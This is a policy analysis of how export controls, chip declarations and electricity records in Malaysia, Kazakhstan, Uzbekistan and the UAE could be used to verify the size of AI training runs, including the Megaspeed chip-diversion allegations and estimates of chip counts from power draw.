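The November rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. The older rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and capped total TPP for some of them. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also added a control on the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced closed models. Approved companies could have built data centers abroad with fewer restrictions. According to JD Supra, companies from a listed group of countries could have obtained a "universal" authorization covering most of the world, while most others could have applied for a "national" one. The November rule has no country caps. These would have been the most relevant part of the older rule for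 relocated training runs, because they would have limited how much computing power could build up in one host state, regardless of who used it.

Some accounts date the end of the Diffusion Rule to 2025 and others to 2026 because the two announcements came so far apart. The rule stayed in the regulations between the announcements, and an unofficial copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026, still included instructions for license applicants on how to handle the per-country allocations.

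### Reaching operators abroad

The US government can put pressure on a foreign data center through the company that operates it. A study of 775 data-center projects outside the United States found that US companies operate 48% of them by investment value. These companies have headquarters and executives under US jurisdiction, so American authorities can demand their records or fine them even when the servers are in Johor or Jakarta. Congress could also require them to report the electricity use of their foreign sites, including those in countries with no disclosure rule of their own, although a host state could object or forbid it. The November rule's monthly reports cover only chips.

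The 48% is a share of investment, not of AI chips or megawatts, and the share in any single host country could be very different. The 48% could also shrink. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by the president about possibly restricting the data centers that US companies operate abroad. If American operators withdrew, others would run those sites, and the US government would lose this source of influence.

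For the other operators, US jurisdiction depends on the chips. National Law Review explains that advanced chips made abroad can fall under US export rules and remain subject to them after being built into a foreign server. Datasection, for example, has to follow the November rule even in Sydney if it wants to keep buying from Nvidia. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or by adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts what US suppliers may sell them.

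This works best against an operator that plans to grow. An operator that already has enough chips for a single training run has less to lose, and a run can finish in about the ninety days that BIS allows for a license.

### What the rule leaves open

The November rule places no limit on the size of a training run. A US company could train a model on 100,000 chips in Malaysia, and the rule would require only the supplier's monthly reports. A French company could do the same in Japan without a license if no restricted company was involved. For a Chinese company, the data center's supplier needs a license for less than a hundredth of that computing power, even if the company only serves a finished model to customers. BIS can grant that license case by case, so a large Chinese run abroad could still be legal. An agreement to cap training runs would need a different trigger, though it could reuse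 the rule's TPP totals and its concept of linked data centers.

The rule also covers only chips under US jurisdiction, whereas a power meter works with any chip. A host state that could get enough chips made without US technology could therefore avoid the rule. BIS has tried to make such chips harder to get. According to Holland & Knight, chip factories anywhere now need a license to deliver certain advanced chips if BIS has neither approved nor authorized the designer.

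American courts may narrow the rule. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be claiming new authority to regulate a service that non-US companies provide. The firm adds that BIS earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed Congress to grant this authority. In December 2025, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) promoted the bill with a statement that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that a first version stalled in the Senate and that a revised one passed the House despite resistance from industry and foreign governments. The requirement for data centers that already have their chips is probably the most vulnerable part, because continuing a lease doesn't involve shipping anything.

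Enforcement is also a problem. According to BIS's own press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule.

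The customer checks rely heavily on what data centers choose to tell their suppliers. The data center in Huang and Lin's suitcase story had suggested using a Malaysian entity, so it probably would not have told a supplier who its customer was. A utility has less reason to protect such a customer, and its records could expose an operator that declares 760 H100s but draws 20 MW. BIS has no general right to a foreign utility's records, so it would depend on the host government to collect and share them. Malaysia has said it will start asking its data centers to report their chip imports and power use.

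## Malaysia begins to ask for chip and power data

On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that his officials lacked the information to enforce the new US restrictions. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. By then Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 were operating. The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar* estimates that all 117 will have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW when finished, enough for a hundred training runs of 230 MW each.

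The government knew much more about electricity. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟定数据中心自行供应水电条例*, the energy minister told Parliament that data centers had contracted for 2,346 MW by August 2026 and were using 1,374 MW. Another parliamentary reply, covered in *Data Centre Electricity Demand In Malaysia Projected To Surge To 31%*, put their annual consumption at 10,544 gigawatt-hours, an average of about 1,200 MW, which is fairly close to the minister's usage figure. These are national totals, but they were presumably added up from individual customers' contracts and meters.

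Malaysia had no comparable record of chips, because companies can import them without a permit. Some of the information exists in trade records, which The New York Times used to count more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to a single Malaysian company within about a year, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. Johari probably meant that his ministry had no register of its own. He asked the US government for a list of importers, and BIS should soon have a good one, since chip shipments to Malaysia now require either a license or a monthly report from the supplier.

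### The permit rule of July 2025

Malaysia already regulated chips leaving the country. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's statement *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) introduced a permit requirement for exporting such chips or moving them through Malaysia to another country. The requirement took effect on 14 July 2025. Its legal basis is a catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on the official control list. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the goods.

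Some news reports got the date or scope of this rule wrong. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates it to July 2026. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) is the same article but says "July last year", which matches the ministry's statement. Wong, in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*, wrote that chips "entering or leaving" Malaysia would need permits, but the statement doesn't mention imports. In November 2026 the ministry confirmed that importing AI chips requires no permit, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

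The permit rule barely affects a relocated training run, because the chips enter Malaysia once, without a permit, and stay there while a foreign customer uses them. The rule is also weak on its own against smuggling, because customs officers have no list of the chips that should still be in the country.

### What the planned law would collect

On 12 November 2026, Johari announced a rule that would require data centers to report their electricity use and the number of AI chips they bring in. The government also wants to know where each facility is, who operates it and which large cloud companies are behind it, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). Supervision would continue after a project wins approval. The Digital Ministry is drafting a data center bill that would probably include these requirements, and it expects to put the bill before Parliament in 2027 if the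 government approves it. The February deadline for US licenses will therefore probably pass before Malaysia can compel anyone to report.

The duty to declare chips would apply only to those under US export control. "It will not cover other GPUs," Johari told The Star, using the common name for the kind of processor Nvidia sells. This scope makes sense for stopping the smuggling of American chips, but it leaves a serious gap for verifying a limit on AI training, which would also have to cover models trained on Chinese-made chips. It is also unclear whether a data center without controlled chips would still have to report its electricity use.

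Some operators may not know who uses the chips in their buildings. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that this applies especially to colocation operators, which rent out space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. He added that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that most were bound by confidentiality agreements. He wants a secure, confidential reporting system, which would probably make operators more willing to report. Johari has so far offered to share data abroad only by answering US government questions about where particular chips are.

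The government also plans to charge data centers for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. In Johari's example, an operator that books 100 MW and uses 50 MW would also pay for the other 50. Data centers now use only 58.5% of their contracted capacity, and the charge is meant to stop them from booking capacity one to three years before they need it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, the charge would also make it more expensive to reserve power for chips that are actually in China. It might also help verifiers indirectly, because if operators stop overbooking, a new grid contract will be better evidence of how much computing is about to arrive.

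Malaysia's Energy Commission is drafting a framework for data centers that generate their own electricity, to relieve the national grid. This could make power monitoring harder, because a utility's meter would miss some or all of that electricity. The disclosure law could avoid the problem by requiring data centers to report all the electricity they use, including what they generate themselves.

### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

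The announcement followed renewed attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces Megaspeed to an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, created in 2023. Megaspeed reportedly bought $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. Speedmatrix imported servers and chips and ran them as a tenant in Malaysian data centers.

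News reports often conflate two allegations against Megaspeed. The first is that it rented its chips to Chinese customers, particularly Alibaba. Most of the industry considered such rentals legal before November 2026. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites an unnamed source who said that Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. The second allegation is that Megaspeed diverted chips into China, which would be smuggling.

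Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. In December 2025 it said that BIS, MITI and Nvidia had carried out several on-site inspections and reviews and found no evidence of wrongdoing. MITI disputed part of this in November 2026, saying that its visits to the data centers were routine monitoring and did not clear the company. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips.

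None of the inquiries had produced a public finding of smuggling by the start of December. On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies on the Entity List. For Apex it cited a "significant risk" of involvement in smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. That is a much weaker claim than saying Apex smuggled anything, and Alibaba called the listing "erroneous". The US Justice Department has an open criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed and six individuals to find out whether servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere.

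Malaysian police opened an investigation in April 2025 into whether the country had served as a transit hub, but the home minister would not say whether the investigation covers either company. MITI and the customs department are checking whether imported chips were re-exported. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* quotes Johari as saying that he had not yet seen any documents showing that data center tenants had re-exported chips.

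Electricity records could help distinguish the two allegations, because chips that Alibaba rented in Malaysia would have used Malaysian power and chips that went to China would not. At about $69,000 per chip, the price of ByteDance's planned systems in Malaysia, $4.8 billion buys roughly 69,000 chips. Using the earlier conversion for Nvidia's 72-chip systems, they would draw about 160 MW at the site boundary, more than a tenth of what all Malaysian data centers used in August 2026. This estimate is rough because Megaspeed also bought older and cheaper chips and reportedly sent some of them to Indonesia. But if Speedmatrix and its sister companies had been drawing only 20 MW, investigators would have good reason to ask where the rest of the hardware was.

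Investigators would need figures for each tenant, because a utility normally meters the whole building. Landlords keep such figures. In February 2026, Bridge Data Centres told its lenders that it had given another cloud provider 68.4 MW previously earmarked for Megaspeed at one Malaysian facility, according to Bloomberg. An investigator could start with a record like this, though it isn't evidence of smuggling, since a tenant can give up space for many reasons.

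### Estimating the number of chips from a power reading

Smaller discrepancies are much harder to find. Tom's Hardware considers it "virtually impossible" to determine a facility's AI chip count accurately from its power use alone. One reason it gives is that chips don't necessarily draw their rated power under real workloads.

How bad is the uncertainty? Suppose a site draws 100 MW. A modern data center in a hot climate might have a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4. Including its share of the server, each chip might need anything from 1.3 kW, slightly more than the earlier estimate for an H100, to the 1.94 kW of a GB300. The extremes are:

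- 100 MW ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.94 kW ≈ 37,000 chips
- 100 MW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.3 kW ≈ 64,000 chips

An official who had only the meter reading could therefore overlook a discrepancy of 27,000 chips. Most of the range comes from not knowing the type of chip. If the law required operators to name the chip model, and the site held only GB300s, the range would shrink to between 37,000 and 43,000. With a measured PUE of 1.3, the estimate would be about 39,600. The main remaining uncertainty would be how hard the chips were working.

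Tom's Hardware is right about power use alone, but the planned law would also collect the operator's own chip count, and checking a declared number is easier than estimating an unknown one. If a site declares 100,000 running GB300s but draws only 100 MW, some of the chips must be idle, not yet installed or somewhere else. Tom's Hardware notes that chips may wait a long time between import and installation, so a low reading is reason to question the operator but not enough to accuse it.

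A power reading that is too high for the declared chips matters more to someone verifying limits on AI training than one that is too low, because the site could hold undeclared chips. But operators only have to declare US-controlled chips, which undermines this check. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 GB300s and its site draws 100 MW. At a PUE of 1.3, those chips would account for about 25 MW. The other 75 MW could power ordinary cloud servers, or tens of thousands of Chinese AI chips that the operator has no duty to declare. Malaysia could fix this by requiring operators to declare all AI chips above some level of performance, whoever made them.

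### What inspections and serial numbers would add

According to Tom's Hardware, Johari did not specify whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Either would help, and they work best together. Serial numbers identify individual chips, so officials could compare an operator's list with the manufacturer's sales records, which they can't do with only a total of 40,000 chips. Investigators could also use the serial number of a chip that later turned up in China to trace it to whoever had imported it, which a total wouldn't allow either.

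Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a tenth of the chips on a list were missing and an inspector asked to see 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300. That seems manageable even at a site with 40,000 chips. However, opening servers interrupts work, so operators would probably prefer to have software read the serial numbers, and software readings are easier to falsify.

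The dispute over MITI's visits to Megaspeed's data centers suggests why the list matters. Without a record of what the company had imported, officials could have seen rooms full of working chips without knowing whether any were missing.

Power data would still be useful alongside inspections, because an inspection shows only that a chip was in the building on a certain day, while electricity use shows whether it was working during the following months. Once verifiers know the number and type of chips, they can use the same 100 MW reading to estimate how intensively the site uses them, which is closer to what they want to know when checking training limits.

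### Why Malaysia acted

American pressure explains most of the chip rules. When Malaysia introduced its export permit in July 2025, it faced a 25% US tariff, and Washington had just warned it about goods rerouted through its territory. In its statement, the ministry told companies to comply with international obligations "to avoid any secondary sanctions on their businesses". The plan for a disclosure law came 16 months later, within days of the renewed Megaspeed scandal and shortly before the US government issued its remote access rule.

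Malaysia also has a lot of investment to lose. Data centers have brought in nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, and they made up 35.2% of all investment approved in the first nine months of 2026. Most of these projects would be worth much less without American chips. Johari said operators who didn't want to follow the US rules "should not operate in Malaysia".

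Malaysia's cooperation has limits. MITI says that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* reports that, on the day Johari asked for the list of importers, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament that Malaysia would not accept conditions that kept China or any other country from investing and producing chips there. The exemption for other chips fits this position. Malaysia is prepared to count the hardware that concerns the US government, but it has not offered to monitor AI computing in general.

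A government that depended less on US chips would have little reason to copy the chip part of the law, but it might still want the electricity part. Malaysia expects data centers' share of its power consumption to rise from 7% to 31% by 2035, and no energy ministry can plan for that without knowing how much power individual sites will need. Neighboring Singapore passed a law in October 2026, before the latest US rule, to make data centers more resilient and energy-efficient. Data centers with at least 3 MW of computing load will have to meet PUE requirements and record sustainability figures, according to The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback*. Singapore also depends on US chips, so its law doesn't prove that a less dependent government would adopt similar rules, but these requirements have an obvious domestic purpose.

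Malaysia has offered to share information with Washington about chips that the United States can withhold. A host state with other chip suppliers would need a different incentive to share, and one that also had plenty of spare electricity might not collect the data at all.

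## Kazakhstan's planned gigawatt site beside its coal plants

Kazakhstan used slightly more electricity than it generated in 2025, yet it is offering foreign companies up to a gigawatt for AI data centers. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev announced the project, Data Center Valley, in January 2026. The site is in Ekibastuz, a coal town in the northeast, and its advertised electricity price starts at 2.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan builds $5 billion AI data center hub in Ekibastuz*. A gigawatt could power four 230 MW training runs at once.

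Two nearby coal plants, GRES-1 and GRES-2, will supply the electricity, and investors may be able to take it directly from them, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan in Talks With Global Tech Giants for Data Center Valley*. The main foreign partner is Firebird, an American company that opened a large AI data center in Armenia in August 2026. Its Kazakh subsidiary will finance the computers, while the state-owned telecom company Kazakhtelecom provides power, cooling and network connections, according to Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan, Firebird Ink $10 Billion AI Deal With Nvidia Support*. If this arrangement holds, Kazakhtelecom will know how much electricity Firebird's chips use, so the Kazakh government will hardly need a disclosure rule to find out. Verifiers abroad would still depend on the government to share the figures.

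### What exists so far

No data center is running in Ekibastuz yet. Birbayeva (2026), in *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Valley Targets 1 GW Capacity by 2029*, describes the state of the project on 6 November:

| Part of the project | Power | Status | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data center | 68 MW | Crews are laying foundations | April–June 2027 |
| Firebird's data center | 164 MW | Excavation is 70% complete | July–September 2027 |
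| Third data center | 72 MW | Planned | October–December 2027 |
| Second phase, with Gaw Capital, Boosteroid and Firebird | 480 MW | Preliminary agreements | by 2029 |
| Second phase, with three other companies | 240 MW | Negotiations | by 2029 |

The five rows total 1,024 MW, so reaching 1 GW by 2029 requires every preliminary agreement and negotiation to succeed at roughly its current size, unless some partners use their options to expand. ServerNews' *Firebird AI построит в Казахстане ИИ ЦОД мощностью 480 МВт* attributes the 480 MW to Firebird alone in its headline, but the article names all three companies.

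Even the 2027 dates look optimistic. In August, the plan was to commission the main buildings of the first data center by the end of 2026, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to commission first facility of Data Center Valley by June 2027*. Three months later, crews were still working on the foundations, but the opening date hadn't changed.

Kazpravda's *NVIDIA отметила роль «Казахтелекома» в развитии ИИ-инфраструктуры Казахстана* reports that Kazakhtelecom already has 400 of Nvidia's H200s and 480 B300s in Astana and Almaty. At about 1.2 kW for each H200 and 1.94 kW for each B300, they would draw around 1.4 MW, not counting cooling. The first phase in Ekibastuz would be more than a hundred times larger.

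### Why the published figures differ

Some reports put the first phase at 215 MW and others at 304 MW. The 215 MW figure was originally the capacity of a substation that the project had bought, according to Qazinform's *Data Center Valley*. Officials later used it for the whole first phase and said that customers had reserved all of it. The 304 MW figure is the total for the three data centers in the November plan. They would need 89 MW more than the substation can deliver, so the project needs another connection before all three can run at full power. Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Data Center Valley*, a government press release, also mentions 300 MW that is "already available", presumably the amount the power plants could supply.

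The stated capacities of the individual data centers have grown too, from 50 to 68 MW for the first and from 125 to 164 MW for Firebird's. The older figures may have counted only the computers, while the newer ones include cooling. The increases are 36% and 31%, somewhat more than the 25% overhead implied by the planned PUE of 1.25 in The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances 1 GW Data Center Valley Project in Ekibastuz* (2026). Alternatively, the partners may have decided to build more.

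The dollar figures also refer to different things. The $30 billion is the ministry's early estimate for the whole gigawatt, and the $10 billion is the package that Kazakhstan signed with Firebird in June 2026. *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* (Stan, 2026) puts the first phase of 125 MW at about $5 billion, including $1 billion from Kazakhtelecom. The prime minister has since announced another 125 MW for 2028, according to Qazinform's *Data processing center to open in Kazakhstan’s Ekibastuz in 2027*. If the second 125 MW costs the same as the first, the $10 billion would pay for 250 MW at $40 million per megawatt, fairly close to the $30 million per megawatt in the ministry's estimate. In November the government mentioned $115 billion, but that covers twenty years of operation and probably several generations of chips.

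It is much less clear how much of this money anyone has committed. Stan writes that most of the $10 billion is still at the memorandum stage. The press release names two agreements, a cooperation agreement and a "binding term sheet" between Kazakhtelecom and Firebird. Marat Beksultanov, who runs the satellite-data company GeoBox, claims that most of the funding comes from the Kazakh government and that little is known about the eventual customers, according to Albeu's *Gara e Azisë Qendrore për Inteligjencën Artificiale*. Kazakhtelecom's announced share is only a fifth of the first phase, so he may be wrong about the planned funding but still right about the money spent so far.

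The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Data Centers* (2026) also questions whether there will be enough foreign customers. Kazakhtelecom's chairman, Bagdat Mussin, says Firebird already has service agreements with major global companies, but he doesn't name any in the government's account. As with Datasection in Japan, an outsider can find out who owns the building and the chips long before finding out who uses them.

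### Can 125 MW power 100,000 chips?

The Bulgarian site Money.bg reported that the 125 MW data center would hold 100,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, the GB300 and its successor Vera Rubin. This can't be right if the chips are to run at full power. By the conversion used earlier, 100,000 GB300s need 194 MW for the computers alone. With the planned PUE of 1.25:

- 194 MW × 1.25 ≈ 243 MW at the site boundary for 100,000 chips
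- 125 MW ÷ 1.25 ÷ 1.94 kW ≈ 52,000 chips at a 125 MW site

If the 125 MW excluded cooling, the site could run about 64,000 chips, still far short of 100,000.

The government's press release ties the 100,000 chips to the whole $10 billion. That is much more plausible, because the two 125 MW stages together would provide 250 MW. The cost also supports this reading, since 100,000 chips at the roughly $69,000 per chip in ByteDance's Malaysian deal would cost $6.9 billion, more than the first phase's budget.

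Nvidia says Firebird's US export license covers 45,000 Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300. With cooling, they would draw about 109 MW, which would also fit within a 125 MW site.

The 2.4 kW per chip used in the calculation above may be too low for the later chips. In Armenia, Firebird (2026) plans 300 MW for just over 70,000 Blackwell and Rubin chips, or 4.3 kW per chip. Some of that is probably spare capacity, and the Rubin chips may need more power each. At 4.3 kW per chip, 100,000 chips would require about 430 MW.

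The mistake in the press reports matters for verification because analysts sometimes use announced projects to calibrate their estimates. An analyst who took 100,000 chips at 125 MW as typical would assume 1.25 kW per chip and overestimate the number of GB300s at other sites by a factor of about two.

### Could national statistics miss such a load?

Demand on Kazakhstan's grid peaked at 17,724 MW on 18 December 2025, and the country used 124.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year, as Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water*, reports from figures by KEGOC, the national grid operator. One gigawatt running all year comes to 8.76 TWh. Compared with those totals, the shares are:

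| Load | Share of 2025 peak | Electricity used | Share of 2025 consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW for a year | 5.6% | 8.76 TWh | 7.0% |
| First phase, 304 MW for a year | 1.7% | 2.7 TWh | 2.1% |
| One 230 MW training run for 90 days | 1.3% | 0.5 TWh | 0.4% |

At a full gigawatt, the site would be hard to miss in Kazakhstan's national electricity totals. Consumption rose by 3.8% in 2025, or about 4.6 TWh, and the finished site would add nearly twice that. An analyst who had only those totals would look for a cause, and few single customers could account for the increase.

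Someone who didn't already know about the site probably wouldn't find a single 230 MW training run in Kazakhstan's annual electricity consumption. The run would use 0.5 TWh, about a ninth of the growth in 2025, and a cold winter or a new factory could easily explain an increase of that size. Total consumption is also rising, and the Energy Ministry expects it to grow by roughly 28% between 2026 and 2032, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan well positioned to become regional data center hub, says expert*. Monthly or hourly figures would make the run easier to find.

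National totals for electricity use also come from the host state, which might have promised the operator discretion. Falsifying them isn't easy, because consumption has to match what the country's power plants generate plus what it imports. In 2025, Kazakhstan's plants generated 1.5 TWh less than the country used, and it imported the difference from its neighbors, which presumably keep their own records. The site's first phase alone would use more than that each year, so imports would have to rise unless new power plants open in time.

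KEGOC, the grid operator, would find the site hard to overlook. Its chairman, Nabi Aitzhanov, said in November that its forecasts already include the data centers and still show a surplus of 2.8 GW in 2029. Tokayev was less optimistic in October, when he said that annual output was clearly not enough for the country's plans. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Targets Energy Self-Sufficiency by 2027, Surplus by 2029* (2026) reports that in January the government hoped to meet domestic demand by early 2027, partly through new plants. The first data centers should open well before the forecast 2029 surplus. This shortage is useful to a verifier because a grid operator with little spare power has to plan carefully around a new load of 304 MW.

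The option to take power directly from the plants could leave KEGOC with less information about the site's power use. If a private line ran from GRES-1 to a data center, the load might bypass the national grid's meters. The power plant would still have to burn coal to generate the electricity, so its own records would include the load.

Dinara Berdigulova, a doctoral researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Qazinform that Kazakhstan should require more documents from operators before it connects data centers above 50 to 100 MW: audited demand forecasts, proof of financing, construction schedules and grid impact studies. She wants operators to pay for the costs they create, but the documents would also give the government detailed information about every site large enough for a big training run.

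She also suggests cheaper off-peak electricity so that operators shift flexible work, including some AI training, to the night. This could make monitoring harder, because the load would be less flat and less like the pattern that analysts look for. The effect would probably be small, because a company that has paid $69,000 for a chip has little reason to leave it idle during the day.

### What distance costs a training run

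The ministry estimates the network delay between Ekibastuz and outside hubs at 80 to 88 milliseconds. Mussin later said, in October 2026, that Kazakhtelecom had cut the delay from 90 to 70 milliseconds and hoped for 45 to 50 with a new cable across the Caspian Sea, according to Trend's *Kazakhstan targets computing power exports starting in 2027* (2026). These are presumably round-trip times. The round-trip delay to Frankfurt, about 4,500 km away, can't fall much below 45 milliseconds, because light takes that long to travel there and back through glass fiber.

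The delay hardly matters for a training run inside one site. In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, combine their results and adjust the model's weights. They exchange these results over the local network, where a message typically takes microseconds. The run needs the outside connection mainly to bring in the training data and take out the finished model.

How long those transfers take depends on the capacity of the connection. Take 80 terabytes of training data, the amount that engineers flew to Malaysia in suitcases, and a 2-terabyte copy of a model, which is the size of a trillion weights at two bytes each:

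- 80 TB × 8 = 640,000 gigabits; at 10 gigabits per second, 64,000 seconds, or about 18 hours
- 2 TB × 8 = 16,000 gigabits; at 100 gigabits per second, 160 seconds, or under three minutes

Transferring the 80 terabytes in eighteen hours would take less than 1% of a ninety-day run. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take 74 days, and carrying the data on physical drives would start to make sense. A site that wants to attract foreign developers therefore needs high capacity much more than low latency.

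A shorter delay matters more to people using finished models or other cloud services than it does for training. Boosteroid, a second-phase partner, streams video games, and players notice a lag of 80 milliseconds. Kazakhtelecom's efforts to shorten the delay suggest it expects to sell such services as well as training. If so, part of the gigawatt would go to inference or gaming, and the site's total power would be an even less reliable guide to the size of any training run there.

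The delay matters if one training run uses chips at distant sites, such as Ekibastuz and Frankfurt. How much it matters depends on how the developer divides the work. Suppose the chips at both sites share the calculations for every layer of a 100-layer model and have to exchange results four times per layer, or 400 times per step. At 80 milliseconds per exchange, the chips would wait 32 seconds in every step, while the calculation itself might take ten.

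Developers can avoid most of this waiting by keeping a full copy of the model at each site and having each copy process different data. The sites then need to exchange data only once per step, so the 80-millisecond delay matters little, but the amount of data becomes a problem. For a trillion-weight model, the sites would have to send each other about 2 terabytes of corrections after every step, which takes 160 seconds even at 100 gigabits per second.

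The sites could exchange corrections less often. If they trained separately for 500 steps of ten seconds each between exchanges, each exchange would add about 3% to the training time, though the model might learn less from each step. Faster connections or compressed corrections would shorten the exchanges. A distance of several thousand kilometers therefore makes a split run less efficient, but a verifier shouldn't rule one out for that reason alone.

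### The US license and Chinese customers

Firebird needed US permission to bring its chips to Kazakhstan, even though the country isn't one of the five that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) singled out in November 2026. The company says it has export authorization from BIS for Data Center Valley. The requirement probably comes from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which extended chip controls first aimed at China to many other countries. Firebird evidently wasn't exempt despite having its headquarters in the United States.

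The license covers fewer than half of the 100,000 planned chips. Unless BIS has issued another one, the US government will decide whether to license the rest before the site reaches its full size. It could attach conditions, such as regular reports on electricity use, which would give it power data from a country where it can't order anyone to publish them.

The November rule would require a separate license for renting to Chinese customers, except on a small scale. Kazakhtelecom's early negotiations involved more than 20 large cloud companies from the United States, China and India. Some Chinese companies are already withdrawing from leases elsewhere. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, canceled a $150 million contract to lease B300 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

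In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica, a US initiative on AI supply chains, and WAICO, a Chinese initiative, according to UA.News' *Firebird.ai receives license for 45,000 Nvidia GPUs for Kazakhstan*. The US State Department had said in a draft note that countries couldn't belong to both, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio later said that Central Asian countries could work with whomever they liked on AI infrastructure. If BIS refused the remaining 55,000 chips, Kazakhstan might try to buy Chinese ones. American license conditions wouldn't apply to those chips, but their power use would still show up in KEGOC's figures or the power plants' records.

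### Uzbekistan's mixed zone

Uzbekistan is also spending public money to attract international AI companies (Minbaev, 2026, *What Central Asia's AI Investments Should Deliver*). It plans a special zone for AI and data centers in Karakalpakstan, in the country's northwest, with six projects worth $8 billion. The government has told officials to arrange a reliable 1 GW power supply for investors there (Trend, *Uzbekistan plans $8B AI and data center zone in Karakalpakstan*).

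A month before that announcement, the head of the regional parliament also spoke of six projects, then worth $5.11 billion. Three were data centers and three were cryptocurrency mines, according to Interfax's *Майнинговые и дата-центры за $5 млрд планируется построить на северо-западе Узбекистана*. If these are the same six projects, not all of the gigawatt is for AI. A mine's steady load can look like a training run's, so verifiers would need separate readings for each site.

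The Saudi company DataVolt may open a data center in Uzbekistan before anything is running in Ekibastuz. It aims to finish a 12 MW first phase by the end of 2026 and later expand to 500 MW, according to Trend's *Saudi DataVolt advances $200M green data center project in Uzbekistan*. At a PUE of 1.25, 12 MW would power about 5,000 GB300s, a twentieth of the 100,000 in the standard example.

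## The United Arab Emirates and its licensed chips

The US government could ask for power data before it licenses more chips for Data Center Valley in Kazakhstan. It has already set similar conditions in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where G42, the leading AI company, had to accept security and reporting requirements before it could import American chips. US officials could learn a lot about a training run in Abu Dhabi through those requirements, even if nobody there has to publish power data.

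G42 is hard to separate from the UAE government. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

### From the campus plan to the first chips

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The deal would also let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security. The Middle East has only about 1 GW of data center capacity, according to industry figures in EnterpriseAM, a business publication. Anthropic estimated that a single frontier training run would need 5 GW by 2027.

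With 1.94 kW per GB300 and a PUE of 1.3, plausible for a hot climate, the chip imports and the campus fit together fairly well:

- 500,000 × 1.94 kW × 1.3 ≈ 1.26 GW of new load each year
- 5 GW ÷ 1.26 GW ≈ 4 years of imports, or about two million chips

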